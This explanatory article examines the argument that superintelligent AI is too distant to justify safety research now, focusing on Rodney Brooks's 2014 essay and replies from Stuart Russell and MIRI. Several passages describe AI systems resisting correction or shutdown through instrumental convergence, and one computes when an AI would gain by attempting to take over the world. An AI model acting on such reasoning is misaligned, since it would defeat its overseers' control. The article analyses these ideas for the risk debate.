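# The argument that superintelligent AI is too far off to warrant research now

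## What the argument says and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Neither term has a settled definition, which is partly why forecasts differ. The fear that people might lose control of such machines dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Some researchers answer that such machines are so far off that work on preventing a catastrophe is wasted effort today. The best-known statement of this too-far-off argument is a 2014 essay in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

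*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes caused by accidents or misuse from those caused by loss of control. The too-far-off argument is aimed at loss of control, which usually presupposes AGI or something beyond it. Misuse, in which people do harm with AI's help, for instance by designing a pathogen, does not require AGI. Researchers have already shown that a system built to find medicines could instead generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Even if AGI is a century away, a narrow system could help someone design a weapon this year.

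The case for expecting loss of control starts with the difficulty people have in stating exactly what they want. A machine that pursues the stated goal to the letter may produce something they never wanted, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Whatever its goal, the machine has reason to keep running and to gather resources, because both help with almost any task (instrumental convergence). It therefore has reason to resist being corrected or switched off. If it has also become far more capable than people, perhaps by improving its own design, they may be unable to stop it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, stress that the machine would not have to hate people, because indifference to their survival would be enough.

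AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey covers both social measures, such as review boards for risky projects, and technical ones, such as confining a system or building it to learn what people value. A decade later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) that listed questions that were still open, such as whether anyone can formally verify that a neural network meets a safety requirement, and what the early signs would be that a system was escaping human control.

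### The premises

Sceptics seldom write the argument out in full. Swoboda and colleagues observe that doubts about AI catastrophe circulate mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and that scholars have rarely turned them into explicit premises. In that form the too-far-off argument needs three:

1. AI capable of causing a catastrophe is very distant.
2. A danger that distant does not need work now.
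3. Researchers can do nothing useful about it yet, or their effort would do more good elsewhere.

Therefore, research on preventing such a catastrophe is unwarranted now.

People mostly dispute premise 1, that superintelligence is far off, but that premise alone implies nothing about research. Retirement is far off for a 25-year-old worker, and that is no reason to put off saving. Premise 2 is the step from being far off to not being urgent. Even if research isn't urgent, starting early might be worthwhile because the work costs little or takes a long time to produce results. Premise 3 is meant to rule that out.

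All three premises appear in spoken debates. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the arguments in recent debates about AI risk, records two speakers reasoning that if the risk is centuries away, present actions are unlikely to affect it and future people will be better placed to act, while other severe threats are already at hand. However, their reasoning starts from the claim that AGI is "either far off or their timeline is highly uncertain", which treats two different situations as one. Uncertainty undermines premise 1, because someone who does not know when AGI will arrive has to allow for early dates as well as late ones.

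Whether dangerous AI is distant enough for premise 2 depends on lead time, which is how long it takes to find a solution and put it in place once work begins. If dangerous AI is *T* years away and the lead time is *L* years, people can put off the work for at most *T* − *L* years. With *T* at 100 and *L* at 20, they can wait 80 years. With *L* at 100 they should start today, and with *L* at 150 they are already late. Premise 1 is a claim about *T* only. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) objects that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than superintelligence does. But he doesn't estimate *L*, so his objection shows only that the sceptic has left out lead time.

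Yampolskiy also replies that superintelligence has a non-zero chance of arriving early. That is true but too weak, since nearly anything has a non-zero chance. Sotala and Yampolskiy strengthen the argument by comparing AGI with an asteroid strike. If a civilisation-threatening asteroid strikes once in a hundred thousand years, the chance of a strike in the next century is about 0.1 percent, and most people still consider asteroid defence worth studying. AGI within the same century seems considerably more likely to them. The comparison is a good reply to a sceptic who merely thinks AGI unlikely this century, but not to someone who is sure that AGI will not come for three hundred years. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that person by pointing out that AI forecasters disagree widely and get no quick feedback on their forecasts, so nobody is justified in being certain that AGI is far off or that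 it is near.

A defender of premise 2 can fairly object that this reply would justify too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study of how to make decisions without knowing when AGI will arrive, presents the case for preparing early, which is that being caught unprepared could do far more harm than preparing too soon. It also warns that, taken to extremes, this asymmetry can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. There is always some chance of disaster to point to, so the advocate of early research has to show that the next project would actually help, which brings the dispute to premise 3.

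The bluntest version of premise 3 is that nobody can do useful work yet. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey under the same main title, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing specific safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Littman did not object to raising awareness or scoping out possibilities. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point in reply to the many publications on AI safety, but the number of papers doesn't show that proposals made so early would fit the machines that eventually arrive, which is what Littman doubted. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a stronger reply, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that early research might show whole classes of design to be unsafe, and that this knowledge is most useful before anyone has invested heavily in building them.

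Other sceptics grant that early work might achieve something but say the effort belongs elsewhere. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that should not be spent on unlikely futures, and Daniel Dennett described attention to AGI risk as an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar view, the Distraction Argument, according to which talk of AI catastrophe diverts attention and money from the harms of present systems. They find no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI, for which the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and they note that more money could pay for work on both present and future problems. Their reply concerns society as a whole, and a single researcher deciding how to spend the next three years still faces a trade-off. But the researcher would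 face the same trade-off if AGI were close, so someone who argues from priorities is no longer relying on AGI being far off.

Someone can therefore expect AGI in the twenty-second century and still want safety research now, because the lead time might be long or because early results could steer which machines people build. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner took a position in between, holding that dedicated efforts could wait but that people should gather more information in the meantime. Some survey evidence loosely suggests that doubt about the technology does not lead most researchers to dismiss work on its safety. The AI Now Institute's *2025 Landscape Report* (2025) cited an AAAI survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. In the answers on ethics and safety that AAAI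 published, about 72 percent favoured technical research as a way to tackle AI safety. However, doubting current methods is not quite the same as expecting a long wait, and many respondents had misinformation and privacy in mind rather than loss of control.

### Where the argument appears

AAAI had taken up the question once before, in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel met the following February at Asilomar in California, a site chosen deliberately because molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, who later compared fear of AI with worry about overpopulation on Mars. The co-chairs saw little similarity between the two meetings' circumstances, because the biologists had met when their field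 was moving fast and their own research was under a moratorium, whereas AI scientists openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". These views resemble premises 1 and 3, although the panel spoke more of low likelihood than of distance. Yet its members shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computational systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely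 it was. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman summed up the mood as favouring careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action", and added that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds as progress seemed to accelerate. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the origins of that long-running project to the panel.

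Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey covers the argument in its section on proposals to do nothing, under the heading "AI is too distant to be worth our attention". They name the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker, all of whom thought AGI was remote. Of the others cited under the heading, Nordmann and Dennett objected to discussing the risk at all, while Posner and the AAAI panel thought it deserved some attention. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that ignoring AGI risk completely requires confidence in at least one of four propositions: that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that very little effective work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter.

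Yampolskiy's 2021 taxonomy sorts objections to AI risk into six categories. "Too Far" comes first, among the objections about priorities, and is the objection that superintelligence is "hundreds if not thousands of years away". The material of premise 3 appears in other entries. "Something Else is More Important" is in the same category, and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" is among the objections to safety work. The "Too Far" entry, where Yampolskiy states the objection in one sentence and answers it in two, therefore lacks part of the argument.

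These surveys are all by people who reject the argument, and this affects how they present it. Yampolskiy likens some of his opponents to people who deny climate change, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify scepticism by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". In a passage about what he calls AI risk deniers, Yampolskiy quotes the 2009 panel's doubts at length but stops immediately before the sentence in which the panel asks for more research. His earlier survey with Sotala had reported that recommendation. The taxonomies are good guides to which objections exist, but readers have to go to the sceptics themselves for the best case for any of them.

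### Impossible, gradual or harmless

Some writers hold that superintelligence is impossible. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could at most do the same kind of thinking faster. If he is right, the question of when superintelligence will arrive is irrelevant. This view is often confused with the weaker claim that current AI methods cannot produce general intelligence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists several authors who think those methods are structurally incapable of it. The weaker claim leaves open whether other methods could succeed and how soon someone will find them.

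The claim that superintelligence will arrive gradually is about how fast the change happens, rather than when. In a soft takeoff, AI passes from human level to far beyond it slowly enough for people to react. Either a soft takeoff or a sudden one could begin next year or in two centuries. A takeoff that starts slowly also may not stay slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a scenario in which a decade of slow change lulls people into a false sense of security before a breakthrough in hardware speeds everything up.

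The argument that superintelligent AI is far off often appears with the claim that advanced machines would be harmless or would even value human beings, though the two have no logical connection. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She added that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and that the subject distracts from more important things.

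The belief that the machines would be harmless makes sense as a second line of defence. The argument from distance weakens whenever progress outruns expectations, but harmless machines would pose no danger even if they arrived sooner than forecast. Suppose a sceptic is 80 percent confident that dangerous levels of capability are far off and, independently, 80 percent confident that such machines would be harmless whenever they came. The chance that both beliefs are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and the two beliefs may not be independent. But 4 percent is about forty times the estimate above for a civilisation-threatening asteroid strike in the next century, so even a sceptic who holds both beliefs still needs premises 2 and 3.

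## Brooks's 2014 essay and the replies to it

Rodney Brooks has spent his career building robots. *Not Quite HAL 9000, but It Vacuums* (Baker, 2008) recounts how he helped change the field in the late 1980s by arguing against top-down programming, which required complete control of a robot's surroundings, and for biologically inspired designs that could cope with changing environments. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics, which made a factory robot called Baxter. *Rodney Brooks*, his page at MIT's AI laboratory, CSAIL, lists him as a founding fellow of AAAI.

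By 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had publicly warned about AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines surpassed people in general intelligence. Brooks replied on 11 November on Rethink Robotics' website, in an essay that Robohub republished as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He complained of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". That description did not fit Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who had written an article with Hawking calling for more attention to the subject.

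Three days later the website Edge published Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the fear of superintelligence to religious superstition. Edge also invited others to comment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that the conversation was partly a response to Bostrom's book and to remarks by Musk and Hawking (MIRI, 2014). Brooks and Russell both contributed comments, and Russell used his to answer Brooks.

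### A shorter estimate in 2008

Six years earlier Brooks had been less certain that such machines were remote. He wrote *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) for an issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum about the singularity, the upheaval that some people expect an intelligence explosion to bring. He accepted that people are machines made of biomolecules, so engineers could in principle build human-level intelligence out of other materials. He strongly suspected this would not happen before 2030. Any AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred.

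That put him in the middle of the contributors to *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), the special report in which his essay appeared. The writer Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, while Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. By 2014 Brooks had moved to Hofstadter's end of the range. His two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, because the four abilities were only the minimum for an AGI, but he did not explain in 2014 why he had become more pessimistic.

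Brooks also changed his reason for staying calm. In 2014 he relied on AGI being far off. In 2008 he had argued that people would build the new technology into their own bodies and so stay a step ahead of their machines, and he had also expected a soft takeoff. Neither of those arguments requires AGI to be far off.

### How Brooks reached "centuries"

The 2014 essay begins with deep learning, which trains a network of many simple units on many examples. Such networks could already tell whether a picture showed a cat, or whether a rising temperature inside a jet engine meant that something was about to fail. Brooks considered this only one part of intelligence. In his view, a network that picks out cats has very little grasp of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It has no goals, and it cannot explain how it reached its answer or work out what would follow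 if the answer were wrong. This was a fair description of the image classifiers of 2014, but it no longer fits deep learning in general. Language models are also deep networks, and they can now answer questions about such things at length, though people still dispute how much they understand.

Brooks then turned to robots, beginning with the Roomba, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on a schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, avoids falling down stairs, and circles a dirty patch until the sound of grit in its suction system dies down. But Brooks wrote that it does not know that humans or houses exist. It treats a person like any other obstacle, whereas even a sheep recognises people as a special kind of thing. Baxter had a little more common sense. It would stop if it lost the part it was carrying or bumped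 into somebody, but its software did not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it.

Both robots lack a link between the signals they process and the wider world, which researchers call the symbol grounding problem. Brooks described two attempts to give computers the necessary common sense. Doug Lenat and his team had spent twenty years writing millions of logical sentences about the world for the Cyc project, and Pushpinder Singh at MIT had collected everyday facts from volunteers through a website. Researchers had found both collections useful but were still struggling to make major advances with them.

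Brooks took this as a sign of how hard the problem is, but he also acknowledged that there had been little demand for a solution. No one was really trying to connect a Roomba to something like Watson, IBM's question-answering system, partly because it was so hard and partly because nobody knew what the benefits would be. That weakens the inference, because slow progress on a problem few people work on is weak evidence of how fast a large, well-funded effort would go.

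Brooks used the example of flight to argue that more computing power would not be enough. Winged aircraft had existed for over a hundred years before Russ Tedrake and others at MIT got one to land on a branch, which birds do all the time. Faster computers helped, but the researchers succeeded because they worked out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. Brooks thought intelligence was equally unlikely to emerge from more computation alone. He also doubted that brains are computers. He wanted to see a simulated worm brain produce all of a worm's behaviour before he would believe that anyone might simulate a human cortex within fifty years.

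The flight example is good evidence against relying on computing power alone, but it is a poor guide to danger. Aircraft were used to drop bombs generations before one landed on a branch as birds do. A machine can lack that ability and still transform warfare because it is faster or carries more.

Brooks based his estimate on what a malevolent AI would need. By malevolent AI he meant one that intends to harm people and understands them well enough to do so. It would need intentions and goals of its own, a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools more dexterous than people's, and enough insight into human beings to outwit them. He thought that each of these was much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch, and that achieving them would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries".

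For the nearer term, Brooks forecast that if researchers were "spectacularly lucky", the thirty years to 2044 would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and robots using it would be useful tools that were barely aware of people. In a later interview with Martin Ford, he said that nothing yet built was anywhere near as good as an insect and that he therefore did not fear superintelligence soon. But a comparison with animals measures AI by what animals are good at, such as moving around and finding food. By that measure, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have scored below an insect.

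Nearly all of Brooks's essay is about premise 1, that dangerous AI is very distant. He offered little more to show that research is therefore unwarranted now than the remark that worrying about intentionally evil AI was "an immense waste of time". He did not consider how long the research might take or the value of early work.

### If nobody knows the date

Near the end of the essay, Brooks cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI. They had found no difference between experts and non-experts, and a strong tendency to place the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". In the next paragraph he told everyone to relax and made the forecast about the lizard.

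Sotala pointed out the inconsistency in a comment on the essay. As in his survey with Yampolskiy, he held that nobody should be too confident "in either direction".

Brooks could reasonably reply that his estimate did not depend on the record of forecasters, because he had worked on the problems himself and knew how many remained unsolved. An engineer who has watched robots fail to pick up a cup for twenty years does know things that a table of predictions leaves out. However, an engineer can know which problems remain without knowing how quickly people will solve them. The essay's only outside support for a timescale of centuries is a remark by the Berkeley computer scientist Michael Jordan, who said we were "decades or centuries" away from fully understanding the deep principles of the brain. That range includes decades, and it concerns understanding the brain, which may not be necessary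 for building AGI.

Brooks's argument depends heavily on his confidence that AGI is far off. Suppose someone accepts that AGI will arrive within the next 300 years but has no idea when, and so treats every year as equally likely. The chance that it arrives in the next 30 years is then 10 percent. If the range is 1,000 years, the chance is still 3 percent. Nobody has to adopt either distribution, but to get the figure close to zero, Brooks would need positive evidence that rules out the early decades. The failure of past forecasts is not such evidence, because if people who predicted "twenty years" were only guessing, their record does not favour three hundred years over twenty.

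The forum thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* shows a similar disagreement. One commenter agreed with most of the essay and thought safety research "probably mostly premature", but said an unexpected breakthrough was possible within 25 years. Another also expected AGI in the far future but did not endorse the call to relax, arguing that safety work was more likely to succeed if it started early.

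### Judging flight from 1850

In January 2015 MIRI published a longer reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which also answered the philosopher John Searle's review of Bostrom's book. MIRI accused both men of confusing how severe a risk is with how near it is. It wrote that Brooks seemed to assume that anyone who called AI safety urgent thought AGI was imminent and had reached that view by extrapolating trends in computing power.

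Bostrom, by contrast, thought that the leading AI researchers in a recent survey, whose median answers gave a 90 percent chance of human-level AI by 2070, had put too little probability on later dates. He directed an institute that studied technology over centuries, so he would have been unlikely to lose interest if he learned that AGI was 50 years away. He did expect superintelligence to follow soon after the first AGI, but that does not imply that AGI is near. MIRI noted that a person can likewise believe that quantum computers will quickly overturn computer security once they exist without believing that they will exist soon.

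This reply corrects Brooks's description of his opponents, but it does not show that a distant risk deserves work now. MIRI argued for that partly on the basis of lead time, since learning that AGI is 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI would take 250. It also argued that AGI might arrive earlier than expected.

The second reason was an analogy with flight. A scientifically literate person in 1850 who knew the long record of failures to build a heavier-than-air flying machine would have had good grounds for doubting that one would fly within 60 years. But that record would not have justified saying that flight was centuries away, because the person did not understand flight well enough to tell 50 years from 500. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. MIRI argued that, similarly, nobody could confidently place AGI closer to 2500 than to 2100 without already understanding it in some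 depth.

MIRI warned about hindsight in its own example, and added that AI researchers might be in the position of someone in 1750 rather than 1850. An observer in 1500 who said that flight was centuries away would have been right. The example therefore doesn't show that AGI is near, or even that "centuries" is wrong, only that not knowing how to build something is a poor reason for confidence about when someone will. Brooks had used the history of flight to show how slowly hard problems are solved, while MIRI used it to show how badly people judge that from outside. Both lessons are sound, but neither can be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

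### Rutherford, Szilard and the value of one example

Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), opens with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as moonshine. The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. As Physics World's *Leo Szilard* explains, he imagined an element whose nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron and releases two more. Those two split two further nuclei, releasing four, and in a large enough mass the reaction sustains itself. In March 1939 Szilard demonstrated the splitting of uranium by neutrons, and went home with little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Russell concluded that an expert can declare something impossible only hours before someone has the insight that makes it possible, rather than the centuries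 Brooks had suggested.

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote Rutherford as dismissing the use of atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". With that qualification he was right. His laboratory had recently split lithium by firing protons at it, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it released. However, he was more pessimistic than this wording suggests. He believed that splitting nuclei would continue to use more energy than it released, and he had once reassured a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate on a large scale, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet".

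Szilard also did not have a working method within hours. He recalled, in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, that he did not yet see how to find the element he needed. According to an oral history at Web of Stories, he first tried beryllium, which failed, and took up uranium only after hearing of fission. Other scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938. Szilard's demonstration came about five and a half years after Rutherford's speech, which is still very short compared with centuries.

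Physicists' response to the discovery of fission is a closer parallel to the too-far-off argument than Rutherford's remark. By 1939 they knew about fission, and the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge. Yet Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists did not examine the significance of applications carefully because they thought them too distant, and assumed that any weapon would be the work of the next generation. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The physicists knew the right mechanism but misjudged the timescale by decades.

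The physicist Enrico Fermi did give a number. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he first answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when pressed, he put it at 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. They disagreed about how small a probability has to be before people can ignore something so dangerous, not about the physics. Brooks overlooked this distinction between severity and likelihood.

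But one famous mistake doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes. People remember Rutherford's statement because it was wrong. To learn how much to trust a leading scientist who says that something is centuries off, someone would have to collect many such statements, including the forgotten correct ones, and count the failures. Misplaced optimism is also easy to find. In the IEEE Spectrum report, Steven Pinker listed the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars that futurists promised in his childhood. Early writing about atomic energy has examples too. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light people's bicycles. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back, but no ship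 has yet made the trip using fusion.

The example is more useful for showing how a well-informed expert can go wrong. Rutherford reasoned correctly about the methods he knew, but Szilard then thought of one he had not considered. Brooks could have been making the same mistake, because every obstacle he listed was on a route that researchers had already tried. Russell wanted a convincing argument that the possibility of dangerous AI was more than infinitesimal, so he turned to the objectives that people give to machines. He did not claim to have proved that AI would be dangerous.

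### Harm without malice

Russell thought the main danger was the ability to make high-quality decisions. He defined a decision's quality as its expected score on the utility function, the measure of success that the designer supplies. If that measure omits something people value, a more capable machine may do more damage. Russell described a system that can adjust *n* variables but whose objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

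For example, a family asks a program to divide 100 hectares between wheat (*w*), maize (*m*) and woodland (*f*) so as to maximise profit. Profit is 20√*w* + 20√*m*, so each additional hectare of a crop earns less than the one before. There are three variables (*n* = 3), but only two appear in the profit formula (*k* = 2). Converting woodland to crops always raises profit, so the program converts all of it. The family likes its woodland and would have valued it at 10√*f* if asked. The table compares the results, with profit and value in the same arbitrary units.

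| Instruction to the program | Wheat | Maize | Woodland | Profit | Value to the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 50 | 50 | 0 | 283 | 283 |
| Maximise profit plus the value of the woodland | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 267 | 300 |
| Maximise profit, but keep at least 10 hectares of woodland | 45 | 45 | 10 | 268 | 300 |

The program cuts down all the trees, which its formula omits, to raise profit by about 6 percent. The two crops in the formula end up at moderate values. The last row shows that a simple rule can prevent most of the damage once someone knows what to protect, although the program leaves only the required 10 hectares. The rule would not protect something the family forgot to mention, such as a stream.

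*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, connects Russell's sentence to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. Under that theorem, if the objective and limits are linear and a bounded region contains a best solution, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the region. The farm's profit formula isn't linear, but the amount of woodland still goes to an extreme because nothing in the formula prevents it.

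Russell's "often" is an important qualification. A neglected variable is at risk when it competes with the objective for land, energy or some other resource. If the woodland stood on bare rock where no crop would grow, clearing it would add nothing to profit, so the program would have no reason to clear it. But a more capable planner would find more such conflicts; for example, it might discover a way to farm the rock.

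*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks whether modest goals would avoid the problem. In its example, an AI can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by innovative ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An AI told to make as many as possible has a reason to take over the world, whereas one told to make exactly 15 could apparently use the efficient methods.

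Random events complicate this. If the AI loses points according to the square of the result's distance from 15, its expected score is −(variance) − (average − 15)². Working efficiently eliminates the second term, but the AI can still improve its score by reducing the variance, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The post concludes that even an ordinary target gives the AI some reason to seek control over the world.

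The strength of that reason depends on how likely the AI is to succeed. Suppose production averages 15 with a variance of 4, so that the expected score is −4. A successful bid for complete control would raise it to 0, while a failed one would get the AI switched off and leave production at zero, for a score of −225. Trying therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of failure is below 4/225, or about 1.8 percent. A weak system would do better to keep doing its job. Only a system that was almost certain to succeed would have reason to try, so this danger still requires very advanced AI.

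Russell's reply therefore removes malice from Brooks's list of requirements and leaves the rest. MIRI also argued that malice was unnecessary, using Deep Blue as its example. Someone whose life depended on beating Deep Blue would care how well it chose its moves, not whether it truly wanted to win. But to overcome human resistance, a machine would still need to understand the world and anticipate what people do. One participant in the forum thread noticed this, remarking that Brooks had not addressed machines that are merely indifferent to people, but that some of his arguments applied to them too. Russell's example illustrates what could go wrong with a highly capable planner, but includes no estimate of when one might be built.

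Russell continued this line of argument in *If We Succeed* (2022). He used "the standard model of AI" to mean giving machines a fixed, known objective, and argued that this would become less and less tenable in real applications because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly.

### What survives of Brooks's case

Brooks's critics accepted much of what he wrote. MIRI agreed that the ability to design an AGI may lag far behind the computing power needed to run one, calling the point "entirely correct". Russell likewise listed blunt applications of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, among the unconvincing arguments for worrying about AI. Brooks's warning against reading general intelligence into a narrow success also holds up. A program that recognises cats or wins at chess may be no use at anything else, and someone who sees only the success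 can easily overestimate what else the program can do.

Brooks was also right about the scenario he attacked. He named three films, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, and summarized their shared plot as a computer that decides people cannot be trusted to run things and starts murdering them. Russell and MIRI did not defend the idea that machines would spontaneously become conscious and evil. If Brooks was writing for newspaper readers who pictured an army of hateful robots, he corrected them accurately. But the essay, which never mentions Bostrom, does not rebut his argument, because that argument does not depend on malice.

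Brooks's advice to stop worrying is harder to defend, even for someone who accepts his timeline. Bad objectives already cause damage in systems much simpler than a lizard. In 2012 defective code in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, cost it $440 million in forty-five minutes, and as MIRI noted, the software had no malicious intent. Russell argued that researchers would have to solve the problem of aligning machines with human values even for fairly unintelligent systems, once these worked among people. Brooks expected such systems, and ended his essay by predicting that robots would become abundant in homes, farms, offices and hospitals long before any of them had a will of its own. If his forecast is right, research on what objectives those robots should have would still be useful, although Russell did not show that the results would carry over to machines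 far more capable than people.

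## Brooks's dated forecasts since 2018

Brooks's 2014 essay contained little that anyone could check before 2044, when his forecast about lizards ends. But on 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. He explained that pundits, himself included, could say what they liked about AI because nobody held them responsible for being wrong.

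### Seven mistakes in predicting AI

Much of the reasoning behind the list comes from Brooks's (2017) essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. He discussed the magazine version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Two of the mistakes come from judging machines as we judge people. The first, which Brooks discussed as performance versus competence, is inferring general ability from a narrow success, and he had already warned against it in 2014. An image-labelling program in 2017 could correctly label a photograph of people playing frisbee without knowing that people don't eat frisbees. The second comes from words such as "learn" and "understand", which each cover many different human abilities. Learning to use chopsticks is quite unlike learning a tune, and a program that "learns" may be doing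 something different from both.

Brooks also warned against assuming that a fast trend will continue. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because buyers could already carry all the music they owned. Brooks thought AI had never been on such a curve. He argued that deep learning had taken thirty years to mature before catching everyone by surprise, and that no law determined when the next surprise would come.

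Brooks expected AI to follow a pattern noticed by the futurist Roy Amara, in which people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. One reason is that equipment stays in use for decades. The United States was still flying a type of B-52 bomber introduced in 1961, and Brooks had seen factories run computers on Windows 3.0, released in 1990. People who work in software, where releasing a new version costs almost nothing, tend to forget how slowly everything else changes.

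The other two mistakes are failures of imagination. If Isaac Newton were given an iPhone, he would not know its limits. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he would not guess that it needed recharging. Brooks thought people talked about superintelligence in the same way, as something so powerful that no evidence could count against it. Film-makers make the other mistake when they add one astonishing machine to an otherwise unchanged world. Brooks expected people to meet annoying machines, and then belligerent ones, long before any that wanted to destroy them, and to adapt along the way.

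Most of this is good reason to doubt that AGI is near, but it is weaker support for the claim that AGI is far off. If nobody foresaw deep learning, nobody can rule out another surprise next year, and Brooks accepted that there might be more. His point about films is an argument that change will be gradual, but gradual change could begin at any time.

The essay also contains an argument for premise 3, that nothing useful can be done yet. Brooks called it a "vain hope" to prove mathematically that AI systems share human goals, since large teams working for years could not prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. His doubts about proof are reasonable, but proof is only one kind of safety research. The horse example also involves a long lead time, because people bred and trained horses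 over many generations to make them useful.

### The 2018 table

Brooks gave each prediction one or more of three labels. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. He based the dates on how much of the technology already existed. An improvement to something already widely deployed might arrive fairly soon. A prototype was still a long way from use, and something nobody had shown in a laboratory was "a long, long way off".

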